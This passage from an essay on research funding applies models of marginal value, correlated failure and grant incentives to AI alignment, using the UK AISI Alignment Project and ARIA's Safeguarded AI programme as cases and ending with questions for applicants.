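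Setting a problem aside until a better tool arrives works less well for alignment, because somebody may build superhuman AI first, and because a model's proposed solution is much harder to check than a proof. A team that stops is also likely to lose people whose knowledge exists nowhere else. Matolcsi volunteered to write up the Center's plans soon after he joined, but he put it off for more than a year because he never felt he understood them the way Christiano did. If the Center had closed during that time, outsiders would have struggled to tell which of its ideas had failed and which nobody had tried.

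## How funders should weigh these bets

A researcher applies the stopping rule to one project, while a funder has to choose among many. The funder also has to ask what would happen without the grant, whether the chosen projects would all fail for the same reason, and what the grant's terms encourage researchers to do.

### What the money changes

If other people are working on a problem, a grant often changes only how soon it is solved. Cotton-Barratt calculates the value of extra effort on this basis. Suppose a field spends R dollars a year and will eventually find a solution worth B dollars a year. An extra dollar pays for work that the field would otherwise have funded later, so it brings the solution forward by 1/R years, which is worth B/R dollars.

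The field may never find a solution, though, and if it finds one late, it may by then be spending so much each year that an early dollar saves very little time. Allowing for both, Cotton-Barratt gets

value of an extra dollar ≈ pB / (R × ln(y/z)).

Here z is the field's total spending so far, y is some larger total, and p is the chance of success by the time spending reaches y. The formula assumes that the difficulty is log-uniform, that spending grows at a steady rate, and that other funders don't react to the grant. In practice, they might join in or leave the problem to the new funder.

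For nuclear fusion, he guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time the field has used 100 times today's resources. On these guesses, an extra dollar is worth 0.5 × 1,000/(5 × ln 100), or about $22. He takes this as a reason to do a more careful calculation.

The result depends much more on p than on the range of possible difficulty. If the 50% chance required 10,000 times today's resources, the value would only halve, to $11, whereas it would fall to $2.20 if p were 5%. When a problem may have no solution, funders should therefore put more effort into estimating p than into guessing how long the work might take.

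A sole funder can compare spending a dollar now with investing it for a year and then spending it. By Cotton-Barratt's reasoning, the funder should keep spending until the total reaches kB/i, where B is the yearly benefit of a solution, i is the interest rate and k is p/ln(y/z). With i = 3% and k = 1/15, that total is about 2.2 times the yearly benefit. If the funder had assumed that a solution exists but now thinks the chance is only 30%, the total falls to about two thirds of the yearly benefit.

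These calculations don't suit a problem with a deadline, because a solution that comes a year late may be worthless. The funder then needs to know how much the grant raises the chance of success in time, and a single best guess of the difficulty can greatly overstate this. Suppose the best guess is 100 units of effort, others will supply 80 before the deadline, and the grant would add 30. If the guess were exactly right, the grant would turn certain failure into certain success. But if the difficulty is log-uniform between 1 and 10,000 units, the grant raises the chance of success by ln(110/80)/ln(10,000), or 3.5 percentage points. If there is only a 30% chance that a solution exists, the grant adds about one point.

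One point may still justify the grant if enough is at stake. Relying on a best guess can also make a useful grant look pointless. A funder whose best guess was 1,000 units would see no reason to add 30, even though, with the same range, those 30 units would add the same 3.5 points.

Funders can also err by estimating a problem's value and its tractability separately. Suppose a vague proposal is equally likely to lead to work on a modest problem, worth 1 with a 90% chance of success, or an ambitious one, worth 1,000 with a 0.1% chance. Multiplying the average value, about 500, by the average chance of success, about 45%, gives roughly 225, but the true expected value is 0.95. Funders of alignment research can easily make this mistake because the most valuable versions of the problem, such as permanent safety, are also the least likely to have a solution.

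### Projects that fail together

Suppose a funder supports ten projects, each with a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance of at least one success is 65%.

Now suppose all ten projects are approaches to the same problem. It has a solution with probability 0.3, and if it does, each approach succeeds one time in three. Each project still has a 10% chance of success, but the chance of at least one success is 0.3 × (1 − (2/3)¹⁰), or 29%. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, but here they all depend on the problem being solvable. If it is, about three projects succeed on average, although one might have been enough, and if it isn't, all ten fail.

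However many approaches the funder supports, the chance can never exceed 30%:

| Approaches funded | Chance of a solution | Gain from funding one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.7 points |
| 3 | 21% | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 26% | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 29% | 0.2 points |

Once the first few approaches are funded, additional money does more good elsewhere. If the funder keeps five approaches and replaces the others with five independent projects that each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one success rises to 56%. The new projects are substitutes only if they serve the same need. In alignment, they might be ways of confining an AI system, which could work even if nobody finds a training method that makes the system trustworthy.

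The funder could also pay someone to look for a refutation. Suppose such an attempt succeeds one time in three if the problem has no solution. Funding this attempt instead of the tenth approach lowers the chance of a solution by about 0.3 percentage points and creates a 23% chance of a refutation. The chance of getting either a solution or a refutation rises from 29% to 53%. A refutation is worth paying for if it would stop people from funding ten more approaches, or show them how to change the question.

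Preparing for the case of no solution can be an even better use of money. If a solution is worth 100, the tenth approach adds about 0.26 to the expected value. Preparation that cost the same and was worth only 1 if nobody found a solution would add about 0.7. One way to prepare is to research how governments could verify a limit on AI development, which would also be useful if a solution existed but nobody found it in time.

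Finally, the funder can pay in stages. If the first three approaches fail, the chance that a solution exists drops from 30% to 11%, and the fourth approach's chance of success drops from 10% to about 4%. If the projects were independent, three failures would not change the fourth's chance. Working in stages takes longer, so it suits problems without a deadline.

Weighing these bets requires knowing how the projects depend on each other, which is hard to judge from their titles. A funder can take any two projects and ask what discovery would make both fail.

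### What grant terms encourage

Researchers choose projects partly by what they expect funders to reward. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models someone who works for two periods and can either use a familiar method with a known chance of success or try a new one.

Suppose a researcher has two periods to work in and a familiar method that succeeds half the time. A new method has a lower estimated chance of success, but one success would raise that estimate to 80%. A researcher who wants as many successes as possible should try the new method first if its initial chance is above 38%, because they can use it again if it works and return to the familiar one if it doesn't. If the funder ends the grant after a failure in the first period, that threshold rises to 42%, so a researcher whose new method has a 40% chance will use the familiar one instead.

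In Manso's full model, the person can also choose to make no effort, and the funder sets the pay for each sequence of results. The funder best encourages exploration by tolerating or even rewarding early failure and paying well for later success. Someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. The funder also has to commit to this pay scheme in advance and give prompt feedback. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also pushes people towards familiar methods. In a laboratory experiment, Ederer and Manso found that people explored more under this kind of scheme.

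The best-known evidence from real science is *Incentives and Creativity*, a 2011 paper by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso. The paper compares two groups of researchers with different kinds of funding. The first group is 73 biomedical researchers whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI supports people more than specific projects, renews over 80% of its appointments, and gives the other researchers two more years of funding. The second group is 393 researchers who had won early-career prizes and had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose standard grants pay for specified projects and have stricter reviews.

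After statistical adjustment, HHMI investigators published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

The 96% is probably too high. HHMI did not choose its investigators at random. According to a critique on the blog Nintil, they already had 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the comparison group before their appointment. By the end of their careers they had 2.65 times as many, an increase in the ratio of only 16%, although career totals include the earlier papers and so dilute any effect. Adjustment can remove only measured differences, and HHMI's interviewers may have noticed promise that doesn't show up in publication records. The paper also describes a typical NIH grant as lasting three years, when fewer than 10% are that short.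 The study is fair evidence that long, flexible funding goes with riskier work, but weak evidence about how much of the success the funding caused. It also covers only elite biomedical researchers and offers little evidence about problems that may have no solution.

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, found that NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, especially those of new investigators. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) found that the European Research Council's selection also penalised novelty. Among early-career researchers, those who won a grant later did more highly novel work than those who were rejected, partly because the rejected applicants cut back on it. They may have concluded that novelty hurt their chances of funding, so a funder's choices can also change the research of people it turns down.

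Austria's science fund, the FWF, has tried choosing some high-risk projects by lottery. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research*, this made applicants' past citations matter less and seems to have favoured more exploratory work. The FWF also wants its monitoring to take account of negative results.

Tolerating failure seems to conflict with paying in stages. In one mathematical model of research funding, the best strategy is to start many projects and end most of them early. According to the critique on Nintil, however, researchers won't propose a slow, ambitious project if they expect to lose the money before it can show results. A funder can reduce this conflict by judging each stage on whether the researchers ran the test they had promised. A team that shows convincingly that its approach fails should then find it easier to get its next grant.

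### When to reward success

Wu extends his model of searching for approaches to a funder who offers the researcher a share of the prize for success and can vary that share over time. Both want success as soon as possible. But the researcher spends too long on old approaches, because he or she does all the work of thinking of new ones and gets only part of the prize.

If the funder and the researcher both know how hard the problem is, the funder should offer the researcher the largest share of the prize for early success. This encourages the researcher to start new approaches early, and each one keeps adding to the chance of success. The share then falls towards the minimum that makes a new approach worthwhile for the researcher. In one of Wu's examples, a new approach costs half the prize and has an 85% chance of being valid, so the share falls towards 0.5/0.85, or 59%.

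If the problem may be impossible, the researcher becomes more pessimistic with each failure and eventually stops looking for new approaches. The funder may then do better by raising the share over time. If the problem is certainly solvable but might be very hard, the best share can rise for a while and then fall.

Manso's and Wu's results both give a funder reason to reward late success on a problem that may have no solution. Wu's results apply most directly to prizes and start-up companies, since few academics receive a share of what their discoveries are worth. In his model, only success earns a reward, and he leaves out contracts with deadlines. Manso's scheme can also pay for early failure, but it doesn't distinguish a proof that the problem has no solution from other failures. A funder who wants such proofs therefore has to offer money for them explicitly.

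### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with a group of governments, companies and charities. In the complexity theory section of its call, AISI asked for "formal guarantees and impossibility results" about ways for people to supervise more capable AI. Either a positive or a negative result would count as success on several of the suggested problems. One is to prove that the exponential-time procedure behind prover-estimator debate is unavoidable, or to find a counterexample. Another is to find tasks on which a weak checker provably cannot guarantee that a stronger system is safe. AISI also invited "moonshots" on how difficult alignment is.

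UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the results of the first round. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI and its partners shortlisted 101 and funded 60 with a total of £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each. The projects include an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, a study of rules and incentives for AI systems by economists at Yale and MIT, and a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict.

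The money probably made a difference. AISI says in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates, where other funders were less likely to pay. The sums were also large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the previous year.

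The programme also spreads its risks well by covering both alignment and *AI control*, which means preventing harmful actions by systems that may be attempting them. Control could still help if nobody learns to build systems that don't attempt such actions, and so might the economists' work on rules. But many of the suggested problems concern debate and similar methods, which all need human judgment to be reliable enough at the end, so these projects could fail together.

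Feasibility was one of the shortlisting criteria, which may have excluded some of the moonshots AISI had asked for. The funding is also hard to rely on. In February 2026 AISI announced that a second round would open that summer. It later wrote on its page *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. By Manso's argument, researchers who can't count on further money have a reason to choose problems they can finish within one grant.

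### ARIA cancels part of a programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK government set up to fund high-risk research, began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. ARIA wanted to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees of safety. It hoped this would build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees. One part of the programme would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for this.

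In November 2025 ARIA cancelled that part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme director, David Dalrymple, explains that every leading model from the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities the team was meant to create. He told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

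ARIA made the decision because it expected somebody else to solve the problem, not because of any view about whether the problem was solvable. By Cotton-Barratt's reasoning, if companies spend £1 billion a year on similar abilities, the £18 million that ARIA had set aside would bring those abilities forward by about a week. A specialised team might have spent the money better than the average company, but it would have had to be many times better to change the conclusion.

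Later evidence supports Dalrymple's forecast. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann cites a test in which a Claude model rebuilt a 16,000-line piece of scientific software, a job that would have taken an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The results that AI systems produced in mathematics that autumn also support the forecast.

Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that ARIA moved the £18 million into open-source tools that AI agents can use to build mathematical models of systems and prove things about them. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

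ARIA then invited teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. It offers each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, *ARIA*. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group tries to break what they build. ARIA reviews proposals every quarter and may fund none of them. A funder that can decline every proposal is less likely to spend money just because it has a budget.

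The new plan is useful under more conditions than the old one. A firewall with proven security properties would protect a power grid even if nobody solves alignment and governments never agree on gatekeepers. The plan's main weakness is that it depends on other people's AI. Ammann lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. A proof checker can reject a faulty proof from an untrustworthy model, but it can't detect what the specification's writers left out.

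Cancelling before the awards was better than paying for work that ARIA no longer wanted. But applicants had already spent time preparing proposals, and if ARIA did this often, good teams might stop applying. A funder can limit this wasted time by announcing in advance what would make it cancel, such as public models reaching a certain score on a relevant test.

### Long shots and work that pays off either way

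A funder with £27 million could also give it all to one ambitious project. Whether this is better than sixty small grants depends largely on how much money an approach needs to have a chance. Suppose an approach can work, and the amount it needs is log-uniform between £5 million and £100 million. Then a single £27 million grant has a 56% chance of success, while none of the sixty £450,000 grants can succeed. If the range starts at £100,000 instead, each small grant has a 22% chance, and spreading the money is much better unless all sixty approaches share a flaw.

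Long shots are also more likely to lack other funders. A company that sells AI has its own reasons to pay for better training methods or secure software, so a charity that pays for them may change little. Few companies would pay for the Alignment Research Center's attempt to explain whole networks, which Paul Christiano gives about a 10% chance of full success.

The case for a long shot usually rests on a small probability that nobody can check. If a solution is worth 1,000, a project with a 1% chance of finding it is worth 10, which beats safer work worth 5. But if the chance is really 0.2%, the project is worth only 2. The people best able to estimate this chance are often the ones applying for the funding. Funders don't need this estimate to judge work that is useful whether or not the problem can be solved, and they can ask its users whether it helps them.

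When a problem may have no solution, the stronger case is for starting with small grants. A funder can support several approaches that rest on different assumptions, at least one serious attempt at a refutation, and some preparation in case there is no solution. It can then give a large grant to an approach that passes a test its supporters expected it to pass and its critics expected it to fail. If an approach can't be tested cheaply, the funder has to choose between a large grant and none, and should make the large grant only if few others would and the deadline leaves no time to wait.

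### Questions for an applicant

1. What would count as a solution, and what would convince you that there isn't one?
2. If we turn you down, who else will do this work, and how much later?
3. How likely is it that a solution exists, and how likely are you to find it if it does? What are these estimates based on?
4. What is the least and the most effort that a solution could plausibly take?
5. Which of your assumptions do other approaches share, and what discovery would make them all fail?
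6. What is the cheapest test that could show your approach doesn't work, and when could you run it?
7. If the test fails, which approach would you try next, and what would make you stop?
8. What is the smallest grant that would give the project a real chance?
9. What will people be able to use if the problem turns out to have no solution?
10. Will you publish a negative result in enough detail that nobody has to repeat the work?
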